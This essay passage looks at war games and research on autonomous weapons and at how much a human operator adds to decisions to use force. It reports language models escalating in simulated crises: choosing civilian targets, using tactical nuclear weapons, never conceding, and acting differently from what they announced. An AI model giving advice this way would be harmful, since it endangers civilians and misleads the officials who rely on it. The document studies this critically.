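The American research organisation RAND built a game to find out whether a crisis escalates at machine speed when machines make the decisions. Yuna Wong, one of the researchers, describes the game in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). In the game's scenario, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against China, the dominant power in its region, and every side had autonomous systems.

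The fighting in the game escalated until people died, and Wong recalls that "it was a different game after that". The researchers had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy only each other while nobody much cared. The machines also escalated the conflict in ways the players hadn't expected and couldn't manage. RAND attributes some of the accidental escalation to the speed of the autonomous systems, and adds that crewed systems may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones.

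Crews might deter attacks because a state that sinks a crewed ship kills sailors and must expect a response, while sinking a drone destroys only equipment. If so, a navy that replaces its crews with drones makes it less risky for an enemy to fire first. This is a reason to keep people on the ship, but not necessarily to have them make the decision to fire, since a ship with 200 sailors can still have an automatic gun.

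RAND calls the study exploratory, and the published findings don't include a comparison with a version of the game in which the machines were slower. Designers of such games also have to decide how the machines behave. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) changed the rules and combat statistics of a commercial tabletop game to include remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*. Such a game can show how players use the vehicles, but the statistics chosen for the game determine how well the vehicles perform.

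### Autonomy as a threat

RAND's players also set their systems to different levels of autonomy to show resolve. A weapon that fires without human approval makes a threat more believable, because no leader can back down at the last moment.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker gains 10 if its victim gives way and loses 50 if the victim retaliates. The attacker expects to gain as long as the chance of retaliation is below one in six. It would therefore attack a leader who would retaliate one time in ten, but not a machine that would retaliate nine times in ten. Evidence from survey experiments is consistent with this. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites work by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggests that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they reduce human control.

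This gives states a reason to remove people even if people are fast enough and the rival has no autonomous weapons.

But the threat works only if the rival believes it. Outsiders can't see which mode a weapon is in, so a state could falsely claim to have removed its operators, and its rival might ignore a true claim. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation, so a weapon that makes a threat credible may also make it hard to call off.

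### When players don't know what the rival has

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a game from early 2023 that came closer to a proper experiment. Its 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, ran a fictional Green State, whose ally had a territorial dispute with nuclear-armed Purple State. CSIS fixed Purple's moves in advance, so everyone faced the same provocations, and randomly split the players into two groups. One received an estimate of how far Purple relied on AI across its armed forces and government. The other knew that Purple had such systems but not how it used them.

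On most measures, CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups. Both mixed diplomacy and economic pressure with military moves, judged the nuclear risk similarly and chose similar parts of Purple's military network to attack. They differed in the third round, after Purple had struck Green's airfields, ports and satellites. Players who knew about Purple's AI replied with limited strikes, while players who didn't know hit harder, though without nuclear weapons, because they hoped a strong blow would make up for their lack of information.

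CSIS overstates its results when it argues that they count against the idea that AI sets off a security dilemma. Both groups in the game faced a rival with AI, so there was no comparison with a group whose rival lacked it. CSIS itself suggests adding that comparison.

The game also had only 29 players, split into two groups, so it was likely to detect a difference between them only if that difference was very large, such as 25% of one group making a choice and 75% of the other. The one positive result could be a false alarm, because CSIS made at least six comparisons. If each had a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about one in four.

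Still, the result makes sense. States usually know little about how a rival's autonomous weapons behave because the software is so hard to inspect. If the result holds up, this ignorance is more dangerous than the weapons themselves, and a state might make itself safer by telling its rival roughly how its own weapons behave. It could do this without a treaty, but the information might also help the rival defeat those weapons.

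### A weapon that kills by mistake

A larger game tested how people manage a machine on their own side. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) put 214 national security experts into 48 teams that advised the American president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan. An American aircraft carrier and its escorts faced a crowd of small Chinese militia boats, and the Americans had a new AI-enabled weapon. Each team recommended rules for using it. The researchers randomly varied whether the weapon was accurate and whether its crew was well trained.

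Neither had a detectable effect on what the teams recommended. This is worrying, because the hope that states will hold back from unpredictable weapons depends on officials taking unpredictability seriously. But with about 24 teams on each side of a comparison, the test could easily have missed a shift from 40% to 60%.

In the second half, the president used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it misfired and killed Chinese militiamen. Teams then had to respond to a China that was either escalating or trying to preserve the status quo, and this difference did affect their choices. About 65% of the teams that had begun with de-escalatory moves now took aggressive ones, compared with 94% of the teams that had begun aggressively. The game didn't include an accident caused by a person, so it can't show whether players treat a machine's mistake differently from a person's.

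CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, got a more hopeful result from a tabletop exercise on American and Chinese uncrewed ships, submarines and aircraft. The experts concluded that Washington should take the lead on rules for avoiding collisions and escalation, even if China doesn't agree to them, according to Breaking Defense (2024). In the terms of the earlier payoff table, they thought restraint was the better choice whatever the rival did. But a navy loses little by following a rule about keeping its distance, and the same experts might have answered very differently about giving up a weapon.

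### Language models as players

Researchers have also had large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, play these games. The model reads a description of the crisis and picks or writes a response. This task is much more like a presidential adviser's than that of a drone's targeting software, so the games test strategic advice rather than the control of weapons. Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos." He expects armed forces to use the models increasingly for advice.

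One of the first studies of language models in war games, by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in 2024, found that several models tended to escalate. Lamparth and colleagues add that models acting independently in such simulations can fall into arms-race dynamics. This is the closest any of these games comes to the arms race that theorists describe, but newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

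Lamparth and colleagues ran their Taiwan game with people and with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, using 80 simulated games for each setup. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. For GPT-4 the number was 10, and for GPT-4o it was 9. In the first half, all three models were more likely than people to hold fire unless fired upon. In the second half, they were more likely than people to increase defence production.

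The models were poor substitutes for people in other ways. Their choices didn't detectably change when the researchers described every player on a team as a strict pacifist, or every player as an aggressive sociopath. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed with one another. But small changes in the instructions greatly affected their choices. Adding the president's priorities, which began with protecting American lives and ended with avoiding escalation, made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at Chinese vessels.

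Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, examined which targets language models chose in 90 simulated crises. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 all selected some civilian targets. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. The average civilian harm the models accepted, on Drinkall's scale, rose from 16.5 early in a crisis to 27.7 late in it. Models' choices can therefore get worse as a crisis goes on, even though machines don't get tired or frightened. Drinkall tested off-the-shelf models, and a military version might do better.

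### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne's study used newer models and much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level.

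| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Most headlines gave a figure of 95%, but accounts differ on what it measures. Payne reports that both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and demonstrations, in 95% of games, and King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) also uses the figure for threats. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, report that tactical nuclear weapons were also used in 95% of games. Both can be right, because the table counts each model separately. Its percentages work out at 32 of 42 players using tactical weapons, which is compatible with at least one side using them in 20 of the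 21 games, or 95%.

Payne's games included random accidents that sometimes replaced a player's action with a more violent one. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and twice they turned an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Nuclear threats seldom made the other side back down. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

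GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. In games that ended at a set turn, it used them every time and won 75%. The deadline limited how many turns a model had left to win, not how long it could think about each one, so these results don't show whether having less time to think makes war more dangerous. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other features.

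### How the rules shape the result

League and Dawson, of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, ran a similar game between two nuclear powers with a long-standing border dispute, and at first got a very different result. The models avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models began using nuclear weapons.

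The researchers ran each version only a few times and don't name the models, so their results don't show whether newer models have become more restrained. They also let the models write their own moves, whereas Payne gave his a list to choose from. They say they don't know whether the list or the goals explain why their first games were so much calmer than his.

Panda and Reddie suggest that models may also learn to escalate from their training data, because writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than how to accept defeat. They argue that games between models provide data about models and little evidence of how people would behave. This seems right for now, but the objection will weaken as leaders come to rely on advice from models.

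If League and Dawson are right about goals, their result is not very reassuring, because armies give their planners objectives. The result suggests that the objective a government gives an AI adviser may matter as much as which adviser it buys. Payne's instructions may have had a similar effect. He told the models that one of the two leaders was unpredictable, so some of Gemini's erratic play could be a response to that description.

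### Why polls disagree

Most people who answer a poll on autonomous weapons have never thought about them, so a lot depends on what the question tells them. Consider two questions that a pollster might ask:

- Should our army use weapons that choose and kill people without human control?
- If an enemy were using such weapons against our soldiers, should our army be able to use them too?

Someone can consistently answer no to the first question and yes to the second. The first question doesn't mention a rival, so many people will imagine their own country starting the trend. In the second, a rival has already armed and there are soldiers to protect. Campaigners can accurately cite the first answer as public opinion, and weapons makers can do the same with the second.

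People who answer yes to the second question don't necessarily want an arms race. In both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, a state arms if its rival is armed. To tell the two apart, a pollster would also have to ask whether people would still want the weapons if the enemy had verifiably given them up. If most said no, the public's preferences would match the assurance game, and a treaty would give people what they want.

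A survey experiment shows each version of a question to a randomly chosen group, so any large difference in the answers must come from the wording. Detecting a shift in support from 50% to 55% takes nearly 1,600 people in each group, which is easy for an online survey but impractical for a war game. However, survey respondents answer in a few seconds and don't have to defend their answers to colleagues.

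Armed forces may be more cautious than the public expects. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested how West Point cadets use machine advice to identify targets. It summarises earlier research by Lushenko and Sparrow, which found that military respondents trusted AI in theory but had a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". This fits the 2013 poll that Gubrud cites, in which military personnel were among the most opposed. However, cadets have not yet had to fight an enemy with better machines, and doing so might change their views.

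### Do the players race?

An arms race requires players to acquire weapons because a rival has them, but the games played by humans gave almost no one the chance to do so. Every side in RAND's game already had autonomous systems. CSIS varied what players knew about the rival's AI but didn't let them buy their own. In the Taiwan game, the president used the new weapon even if his advisers objected. Most evidence of players arming in response to a rival comes from language models, and it is weak evidence of how governments would act.

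The human players escalated once a crisis was under way, particularly after people had died or when they couldn't tell what the rival's machines would do. They also used autonomy to make threats. But before fighting began, the players in the CSIS game looked for ways to slow the crisis down, and knowing less about the rival's AI made them more interested in diplomacy. This is some evidence against the idea that facing a rival's machines automatically leads a side to take people out of the decision.

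A better test would give officials a budget before the crisis begins and tell some that the rival had bought autonomous weapons, some that it hadn't, and some that it had accepted a limit that inspectors could partly check. If officials bought the weapons in all three cases, the rival's choice would not be the reason. If they bought them only in the first, a credible agreement might stop the race. The third group would show how good the inspections have to be, which the repeated game expressed only as a value of q.

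## What a person in the decision is supposed to add

An official who would buy autonomous weapons regardless of what a rival did probably thinks people add little to the decision to attack, or make it worse. Supporters of human control expect people to contribute several things. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) describes three roles for a person. As an essential operator, the person does something the weapon can't work without, such as steering it. As a moral agent, they judge whether an attack is worth the harm it may do. As a fail-safe, they stop or alter the attack if the weapon malfunctions or the situation changes.

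An officer in an American F-15E filled all three roles on 17 April 1999, during the air campaign over Kosovo. The crew had launched a weapon at the reported position of a mobile radar in Serbia, and the officer was steering it using a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The tape later showed the outline of an Orthodox church and no identifiable radar.

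The officer had about nine seconds, a live picture of the target and the authority to waste the weapon. If any one of these had been missing, the weapon would probably have hit the church. Software might also have spared the church if engineers had programmed it to attack only when it recognised a radar. The case for keeping a person in the decision therefore depends less on examples like this than on situations that engineers don't foresee.

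Scharre expects machines to take over the role of essential operator in many weapons, and often to do it more accurately. Autopilots already do most of the flying in airliners, while pilots wait to step in. He thinks the other two roles may be far harder to automate. Even if a computer aims better than a pilot, someone may still need to check what it is aiming at.

### Situations nobody planned for

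Software follows its instructions even where they no longer make sense. Scharre describes how the onboard computers on eight F-22 fighters all failed when the jets first crossed the international date line. Everyone knew about the line, but testing hadn't revealed what the software would do there. He also cites a 2015 study in which image-recognition software was more than 99.6% confident that patterns resembling television static were animals or other objects, a mistake a person would have noticed.

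People can also refuse. A gunner who receives the coordinates of their own base will probably assume that someone has made a mistake or that the enemy has sent a false order. A soldier can refuse to shoot prisoners. A government that wants a massacre has to find people willing to carry it out, but it needs far fewer people if its weapons don't need operators.

Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions*, by the management professor Michael Santoro, disputes the argument that a person is needed to handle unforeseen situations. He imagines soldiers who have heard that a threat is linked to a white van and then see a white van. They have to judge it by clues such as how it moves and whether it behaves like local traffic. Santoro argues that engineers can build these clues into a model if they are systematic enough to guide a person. When a situation is too new for the model, he thinks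 a stressed person with seconds to decide is unlikely to do better.

The first half of this argument seems right for clues that people can list and record. The second half leaves out the option of waiting. A person who is confused can hold fire and ask for help. Engineers can program a weapon to do the same, but it has to detect when it can't reliably interpret a situation, and the software that classified static as animals did so with very high confidence.

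### Mistakes that repeat

Identical weapons tend to share flaws. Suppose 100 crews each see a column of farm vehicles at night, and each crew independently has a 1% chance of mistaking it for the enemy and firing. On average one crew fires, and the chance that ten or more do is less than one in a million. Now suppose 100 weapons all run the same software, which has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that produces this mistake. The average is still one attack, but there is a 99% chance that no weapon fires and a 1% chance that all 100 do.

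A person who has to approve each attack can stop after the first mistake, provided that they find out about it. That helps because an army or a truce can survive one mistaken attack more easily than a hundred at once. Common Dreams' *Humanity's Final Arms Race* borrows Scharre's comparison of a malfunctioning autonomous weapon to a runaway gun, a defective machine gun that keeps firing after the gunner releases the trigger. The gunner can at least limit the damage by pointing the gun somewhere safe or breaking the ammunition belt.

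People's mistakes can repeat too, for example when every crew receives the same false report. Software has the advantage that engineers can correct a flaw in every weapon once they find it, but they may find it only after the weapons have fired. A low error rate can also hide a serious problem. Scharre imagines a weapon that attacks friendly forces once in every 10,000 encounters. A Pentagon advisory board put the number of encounters for the Patriot air defence system in the millions, and over that many, Scharre's weapon could attack friendly forces hundreds of times.

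### Arkin's case for machines

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known argument that machines could behave better than soldiers. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* begins with self-preservation. A soldier who can't tell whether an approaching figure is armed may shoot first, because waiting could be fatal. A robot can wait, because the army would lose only a machine if the figure attacked.

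Arkin adds that a machine need not feel fear, anger or a desire for revenge. It could avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information into what they already believe. He thinks this contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots could also have better sensors than people, combine information faster and report crimes by the soldiers beside them. He supports his view of how people behave in war with a survey of American troops in Iraq, some of whom admitted mistreating civilians.

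Arkin's claims about machines are more modest than many people who cite him suggest. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he thinks that robots can eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, "but not soon and not easily". His laboratory had tested a prototype only in simulation. Arkin (2015) wanted robots to work alongside soldiers, with people able to override them, and only on narrow missions such as guarding a demilitarised zone, countering snipers or clearing rooms. Clearing rooms is an odd choice for a machine that needs predictable surroundings, since there may be a family inside. He supported a moratorium until such weapons could meet international standards, and he didn't oppose a ban if the humanitarian goal proved unattainable.

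So Arkin's argument offers little support for removing people from combat decisions today. It depends on machines that can apply the law of war, and he says that telling fighters from civilians and recognising people who are wounded or surrendering are still unsolved problems. The philosopher Kevin Schieman explains that the law is hard to turn into instructions because its rules are often abstract, some take priority over others, and the same words can vary in meaning. "Don't fire within 200 metres of a hospital" is easy to program, but "don't cause excessive harm to civilians" is not. Kathleen McKendrick, a British Army major, goes further in the World Economic Forum's *Banning autonomous weapons is not the answer*, arguing that no machine can weigh civilian harm against military advantage and that existing law therefore already rules out unpredictable autonomous weapons.

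A robot that obeyed the law perfectly might still do something wrong. Civilians, including children, can lose their legal protection if they take a direct part in fighting. In a lecture covered by Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity as militaries expand*, Scharre described a case where a robot that followed the rules of war would have fired at a little girl. He asked how anyone would design a robot to know the difference between what is legal and what is right.

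Arkin's point about self-preservation is partly a reason to move people away from the battlefield, which armies can do without removing their judgement. A remotely piloted drone also takes the soldier out of danger, and it keeps a person in the decision. Arkin's argument also assumes that commanders will be willing to lose their robots. Scharre thinks it might be justified to let uncrewed vehicles use limited lethal force to defend themselves when they lose contact with their operators, and a robot with those instructions may still shoot first.

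A machine's lack of anger doesn't protect civilians from the people who command it. Arkin lists reasons why armies kill civilians, including revenge, ethnic cleansing and the belief that it helps to win the war, and says these ways of thinking are alien to artificial intelligence. But leaders order killings for several of these reasons, and a machine can carry out the order without sharing the motive. Arkin mentions that armed forces might be reluctant to let robots refuse orders. Without that ability, a robot's lack of anger would do little to help the victims.

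Both sides tend to make unfair comparisons. Supporters of autonomous weapons can end up comparing tired, frightened soldiers with machines that might exist one day, while opponents can end up comparing today's software with an alert operator who has plenty of time and a clear view. A fair test would give the same mission to the soldiers and machines an army has now.

### When waiting costs lives

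Human approval can also cause harm by taking too long. If a launcher is about to fire at a town, an operator's hesitation can lead to deaths, just as a mistaken strike can. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that restraint can itself be "ethically costly", because a leader who holds back for the sake of moral safety may be accepting foreseeable and avoidable harm.

This is true only where waiting gives the enemy time to act. It is clearly true of incoming missiles. Scharre thinks the time needed for approval would make little difference against attackers on foot, because people run slowly. Waiting can also reveal a mistake. If the crew over Serbia had committed to the attack ten seconds earlier, they would have destroyed a church for nothing.

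In chess, whether a person improves on a computer's play can depend on the time allowed for each move. Scharre argued in 2016 that the best players were "centaurs", teams of people and computers, but that when a player had only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the person added nothing and might introduce errors. He expected that as computers improved, people would stop adding anything in slower games too, and perhaps eventually at any speed. The analogy may underestimate what people can add in war, since a chess program knows where every piece is and its opponent can't disguise any of them.

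### Approval without control

Suppose an operator has ten seconds for each target and sees only a label, a confidence score and an "approve" button. The operator has to justify every refusal to superiors, but never an approval. If a strike mistakenly kills a family, the operator's approval is recorded in the log, and the operator takes the blame despite having had no practical way to prevent the mistake. The people who bought the system, designed the screen and set the time limit may escape blame.

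This is a serious objection to a rule that only requires a person in the loop, because an army could obey the rule without getting any of the benefits. McKendrick notes that operators might be unable to control a system that gives them too much information and too little time. Scharre, who wants to keep people involved, warns that operators who trust the machine too readily are in the loop "in name only". He thinks they need training that makes them exercise judgement and a culture that holds them responsible for doing so.

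Testing can unintentionally make this problem worse. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a “Human in the Loop”?*, points out that developers test a weapon together with its operators, and if the operators keep rejecting correct advice, the developers change the training or the screen. In her example, testers distrust a correct identification because the target is next to something that looks like a school bus. The developers remove the distracting object from the display and the results improve, but the operator then won't see the object if it really is a school bus.

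Santoro would give people different work. Commanders and engineers would decide in advance how to balance missed threats against mistaken attacks, and operators would watch for signs that the whole system was failing instead of checking each target. He would also spread responsibility along the chain, so that an engineer who ignored a known fault would answer for it. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) similarly want people to move from controlling machines to commanding them, as an officer gives a subordinate a goal and limits and leaves the details to them. This works with a good subordinate because they understand what the officer is trying to achieve. But Hepworth and colleagues judge that machines can meet several principles of this style of command only in some contexts.

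People might also end up taking orders from machines instead of giving them. Sparrow and Henschke (2023) argue in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* that future teams are more likely to be humans directed by artificial intelligence. An operator who approves whatever appears on the screen may already be close to working this way.

If no person approves an attack, it may be hard to hold anyone responsible. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that nobody could fairly be blamed if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, replies that our existing moral understanding of war is enough to assign blame. Common Dreams argues that prosecutors would struggle because they would have to prove a guilty mind as well as a guilty act. Whoever is right, adding an operator who has no power over the attack doesn't solve the problem, because the person blamed may not be the person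 at fault.

### A reviewer in numbers

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a machine examines 100 hostile and 1,000 harmless objects. On its own, it attacks 90 of the hostile objects and 50 of the harmless ones.

An attentive reviewer rejects 10% of the machine's correct proposals and 80% of its wrong ones, while a deferential reviewer rejects 5% and 20%. If the attentive reviewer has time for only half the proposals, chosen at random, the weapon must either fire or hold fire by default on the rest.

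The last column shows how many harmless objects the reviewer spares for each extra hostile object that escapes. The figures are averages, so some include half an object.

| Arrangement | Hostile objects attacked | Harmless objects attacked | Harmless spared per extra hostile missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 90 | 50 | – |
| Attentive reviewer | 81 | 10 | 4.4 |
| Deferential reviewer | 85.5 | 40 | 2.2 |
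| Attentive, half the proposals, fire by default | 85.5 | 30 | 4.4 |
| Attentive, half the proposals, hold by default | 40.5 | 5 | 0.9 |

All four arrangements with a reviewer nominally have a person in the loop, but a weapon that fires by default makes about 60% of its attacks without review. Across these arrangements, the number of harmless objects attacked ranges from 5 to 40. An attentive reviewer who sees half the proposals does better than a deferential one who sees them all, because the same number of hostile objects escape and ten fewer harmless ones are attacked. An army might therefore gain more by making its reviewers attentive than by hiring enough of them to review every proposal.

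The default action matters as much as the reviewer. Holding fire by default protects the largest number of harmless objects but lets more than half of the hostile ones escape. Scharre describes a similar choice for uncrewed vehicles that lose their radio link. A "fail-safe" vehicle attacks only targets that a person has already approved. A "fail-dangerous" one may also defend itself with limited force, and a "fail-deadly" one may attack new targets it finds. An enemy can trigger the default by jamming the link. A careful default therefore gives the enemy a reason to jam, but with a deadly one, jamming near a town can cause a massacre.

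The reviewer's value also depends on how many harmless objects are nearby. The machine proposes attacking only 5% of harmless objects, but there are so many of them that 50 of its 140 proposals are wrong. In open ocean with 100 hostile objects and ten harmless ones, it would wrongly attack an average of 0.5 harmless objects. The attentive reviewer would spare 0.4 of those but let nine hostile objects escape. Few navies would accept that exchange, particularly if the hostile objects were missiles.

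The reviewer must also do better than the machine would on a more cautious setting, since engineers could change the setting instead. Suppose a stricter setting made the machine attack 81 hostile and 25 harmless objects. The attentive reviewer, with 81 and 10, would still be worth having. If the stricter setting produced 81 and 8, the army could do without the reviewer. A person improves on a well-adjusted machine only by contributing information or understanding that the machine lacks.

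A person's value therefore depends on error rates, time and the default, and an army can measure all of these. It can plant known targets in trials, count both kinds of mistake, time the reviewers and test each default. The results would be imperfect, since an enemy will behave in ways the trial didn't include and a reviewer who is attentive for an afternoon may defer to the machine after four months of war. The trials also can't show how many hostile objects an army should let escape to spare one harmless one. Somebody has to decide that, and Santoro is right that an operator with only seconds to act is a poor choice.

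The two checks can also work together. The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells, automatically marks the airspace around friendly aircraft and doesn't fire into it. A person then confirms that the target is a rocket or shell and that the area is clear. The software tracks aircraft more precisely than a person could, but the person may notice one it has missed. Arkin has suggested a similar arrangement in which software advises soldiers on the ethics of an attack.

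### The moral claim and the practical claim

People who say that a machine should not decide to kill may be making a practical claim, that machines decide worse than people, for example by killing more bystanders. Or they may be making a moral claim, that leaving the decision to a machine would be wrong even if it decided better.

Evidence on performance can settle only the practical claim. If good trials showed that a machine alone killed half as many civilians as the same machine with a reviewer, anyone whose objection was purely practical should drop it. Someone who holds the moral claim could keep it, but would have to accept the additional deaths. Likewise, a person who sees nothing wrong in principle with autonomous weapons should still oppose one that performs badly.

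Sparrow, in *Robots and respect*, makes the moral claim without relying on the practical one. He argues that the ethical case for autonomous targeting, at least in restricted settings, is stronger than critics have admitted, but that such targeting is still unethical for reasons that don't depend on its consequences. Heller (2023), a professor of international law, also separates the two kinds of argument. He discusses whether only humans can kill with dignity, and separately whether the legal duties of distinction and proportionality require human understanding.

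Davidovic rejects the moral claim. An operator might choose to attack a man because he wears an enemy uniform, carries a rocket launcher and is approaching a friendly base. Davidovic sees no significant moral difference between this choice and telling a weapon to attack anyone in the area who meets the same conditions, if the information is equally good. A critic might answer that an operator who looks at the man could see him drop the launcher and raise his hands. But that operator would have better information, so the objection is a practical one.

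The remaining part of the moral claim is that a person should not be killed unless another person has considered whether to kill them. Experiments can't refute this, but they can show whether a given arrangement satisfies it. An operator who approves each target in two seconds because the screen recommends it has hardly considered the decision, so people who hold the moral claim have their own reason to care how long operators get to decide and how often they reject a target.

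## How soldiers judge and shoot under stress

An operator who gets two seconds per target may also be exhausted or afraid. Researchers have measured how exhaustion and fear affect people's attention, aim and judgement, mostly without advice from a machine. These results show how well people perform before an army adds software or removes the person.

### Three days without sleep

Trainees for the Navy SEALs, an American special operations force, must complete "Hell Week", which is almost continuous exercise with very little sleep. Tharion, Shukitt-Hale and colleagues (1997), in *The Use of Caffeine to Enhance Cognitive Performance*, tested 68 of them. The trainees practised a set of tests beforehand, so the researchers knew their normal scores. After 72 hours of Hell Week, each trainee took a pill containing either caffeine or a placebo, then repeated the tests about one hour after taking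 it and again eight to ten hours after taking it.

| Task | Change after about 73 hours |
|---|---|
| Spotting 20 signals on a screen | Hits fell from 90% to 53% |
| Matching a pattern to an earlier one | Correct answers fell by 16%, and responses took 42% longer |
| Learning a sequence of key presses | Errors rose by 23%, and finishing took 63% longer |

The trainees could still do tasks that needed memory and learning, though slowly. They were much worse at noticing things. This is a bad sign for sentries and for anyone whose job is to watch an automatic weapon and stop it if it goes wrong.

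False alarms in the signal test rose by 181% and then roughly tripled again by the second session. Soldiers who see things that aren't there might shoot at them. But the test also counted any response that took more than two seconds as a false alarm, so some of the increase reflects slow responses.

It's hard to say exactly how much of the decline came from lack of sleep. The averages include trainees who had taken caffeine, and 200 or 300 milligrams improved their scores on several tests, so trainees without it did worse than the table suggests. But the baseline tests took place in the early evening and the first Hell Week tests after ten at night, when people are usually less alert. The trainees were also cold, wet and physically worn out. About 75% of candidates fail the SEAL programme, and more drop out in Hell Week than in any other week, so those still there to take the tests were probably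 tougher than most soldiers.

Shooting got worse too. In *Caffeine effects on marksmanship during high-stress military training* (2003), 62 SEAL trainees aimed a disabled rifle fitted with a laser at a small circle five metres away, which simulated a target 46 cm across at 50 metres. After 73 hours, they took 3.1 seconds (53%) longer to aim, and their miss rate rose by 37.5%. This is a relative increase, so misses could have risen from 8% to 11%, which a commander might tolerate, or from 40% to 55%, which would be much more serious. Caffeine made the trainees faster without making them less accurate, but it didn't restore the accuracy they had lost.

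Experience doesn't seem to protect people from this kind of decline. *The fog of war* compares SEAL trainees, who averaged about three years of service, with officers from the Rangers, an elite US Army unit, who averaged about nine. Both groups took the same computer tests during exercises that simulated combat, and both got much worse at everything the researchers measured, including reaction time, memory and logical reasoning. The declines were larger than those that drunkenness or sedatives typically cause. The researchers expected real combat to cause even larger declines, which is plausible, but their experiments could not test this.

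Advocates and armies sometimes exaggerate results like these. WRAIR, the US Army's Walter Reed research institute, warns in a leaflet on sleep that after a three-day exercise soldiers' "ability to identify and shoot at the enemy decreased by 220%". An ability can't fall by more than 100%, so the figure makes sense only as a rise in errors. Without the original number of errors, readers can tell little from it about how well the soldiers could fight.

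Less extreme training has had mixed effects. *Energy Deficiency in Soldiers*, a review of research on underfed troops, reports that soldiers shot worse after a 21-day field exercise but no worse after a four-day one with severe food shortage. Vigilance and reaction time improved during the US Army's basic training. Lack of sleep probably matters more than lack of food. *Understanding stressors in combination* cites a study of survival training in which lack of sleep impaired thinking more than lack of food did. An army that wants to keep people in the decision can organise shifts so that they sleep, though this can't do much for a unit that has been surrounded for three days.

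### Recognising a face

Soldiers often have to decide whether a man in front of them is the one who attacked them earlier. Morgan, Hazlett and colleagues ran the best-known test of how stress affects this kind of memory at an American military survival school, where trainees go through mock captivity and interrogation. They asked the trainees to identify their captors afterwards (*Accuracy of eyewitness memory for persons encountered during exposure*, 2004).

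The Death Penalty Information Center's *NEW RESOURCE* summarises a newspaper report of a study of 509 Navy and Marine officers. A day after training, only 30% of those who had high-stress training picked the right person from a line-up, compared with 62% of those who had low-stress training. When the researchers showed photographs one after another, the figures were 49% and 76%. Officers who were completely certain were no more likely to be right than those who had doubts.

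The last result is the most worrying for combat, because a commander has to rely on what soldiers say they saw and will naturally listen to the confident ones. The results with photographs are more encouraging, because changing how the officers made the identification raised the high-stress group's score by 19 percentage points, more than half of the 32-point gap that stress had caused in the line-up.

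Other studies have found smaller effects. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Effects of High Stress on Eyewitness Memory* (Deffenbacher, Bornstein and colleagues, 2004) combined earlier experiments and found an average effect of −0.31, on a scale where 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.5 as medium. The line-up result from the survival school is at least twice as large, perhaps because mock captivity frightens people more than most experiments do. Deffenbacher and colleagues also found larger effects when researchers staged a crime than when they caused stress in other ways.

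PsyPost's *United Nations hostage simulation reveals how biased instructions skew eyewitness identifications* reports that participants in a more recent study picked the right person in 38% of the line-ups that included him, and correctly rejected 54% of those that didn't. Stress was only one of the difficulties, because participants had seen several hostage-takers and had waited a week before the line-ups.

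All of these studies test memory hours or days later, so they are relevant to a raid to arrest a suspect, but much less to whether a soldier can see that the person approaching a checkpoint is carrying a rifle.

### Shooting the wrong person

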